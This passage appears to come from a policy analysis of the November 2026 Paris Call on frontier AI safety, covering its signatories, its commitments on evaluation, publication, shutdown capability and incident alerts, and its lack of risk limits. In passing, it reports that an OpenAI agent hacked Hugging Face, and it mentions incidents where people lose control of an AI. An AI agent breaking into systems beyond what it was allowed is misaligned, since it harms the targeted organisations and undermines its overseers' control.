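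On 11 November, Ziegler (2026) still reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi had not signed. Most likely, Japan joined after the first list came out and the article relied on that list. The Dutch text is an official document and the later of the two government lists, so it is the better evidence, although it leaves out the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which the Canadian list includes. The wording also changed, as the French and Dutch versions include verification among the urgent priorities but the Canadian one does not.

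| | Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused to sign | Took part but did not sign |
| Japan | Signed | On the Dutch list of 10 November |
| European Union | Signed | Not on either list, though Finland, France and the Netherlands are |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but Google and Meta did not. The European Commission's absence is odd, since it had supported a more demanding call in September, and it does not seem to have explained its absence publicly.

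#### What they promised

The Call has three main commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and warnings. The table shows the parts that matter most for harmonisation.

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and risk management | To establish a common framework for frontier models, building on existing ones | Who will write it, by when, and how much risk is too much |
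| Publication | To publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository | What counts as sensitive, and who will run the repository |
| Developers' duties | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and be able to shut a model down even during training and internal use | When outside testing is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
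| Alerts | Rapid alert systems are essential, and governments and companies should align how they classify incidents | Deadlines, and whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |

The common framework would focus on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, growing autonomy and loss of control. These are close to the risks the three jurisdictions already agree on most. The signatories left out discrimination, and including it would have made agreement harder. They also gave the Network a role in making evaluation results comparable.

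The promise on publication goes further than the EU's Code of Practice, which requires only a public summary, and only in some cases. If the signatories keep the promise, J-AISI will be able to read results that now go only to the AI Office. For the model that finds software flaws, these could include the number of attempts, the number of successful attacks and the tools the model had, but not the attacks themselves.

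The section on alerts deals with the summer's incidents more directly than most existing laws do. It covers serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI, and warning signs of serious harm, so a break-in that did little damage could count. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, a few months after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing this information and do not promise to share it.

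#### The missing limits

The French AI safety organisation CeSIA said that the Call has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Both points are correct. Without shared limits, two governments could run the same test under the new framework, publish the same result in the same format and still disagree about whether the company may release the model. The Call also sets no deadlines for its promises. The Seoul commitments of 2024 were voluntary too, but they gave companies a deadline for publishing their safety frameworks.

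In the Call's defence, governments have not yet agreed on how to measure most of these risks, and a limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model exceeds it. The Call could still have included a promise to set limits by a certain date for the abilities that are easiest to test, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Without such a promise, the common framework could become another voluntary description of good practice.

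#### What it changes for the three jurisdictions

The American government has made no commitments, so CAISI does not have to publish its results or use the common format. If officials classify a test, American developers that signed the Call may have to choose between being open abroad and keeping the test secret at home. The Call lets them avoid this conflict, because signatories support outside evaluation only as far as it is consistent with existing arrangements.

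In the EU, the Call has little legal effect. Finland, France and the Netherlands cannot tell the AI Office how to supervise general-purpose models, and companies that follow the Code must already give the office most of what the Call asks for.

Japan may have taken on the largest commitment. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. Japan has no compulsory safety standards for frontier models and no authority that oversees their developers. It could treat the promise as a general aspiration, as governments often do with declarations. If it treats the promise as binding, it will have to provide such standards through its review of the AI Promotion Act. Because the promise covers "recognized" standards, Japan could adopt suitable ones from abroad instead of writing its own.
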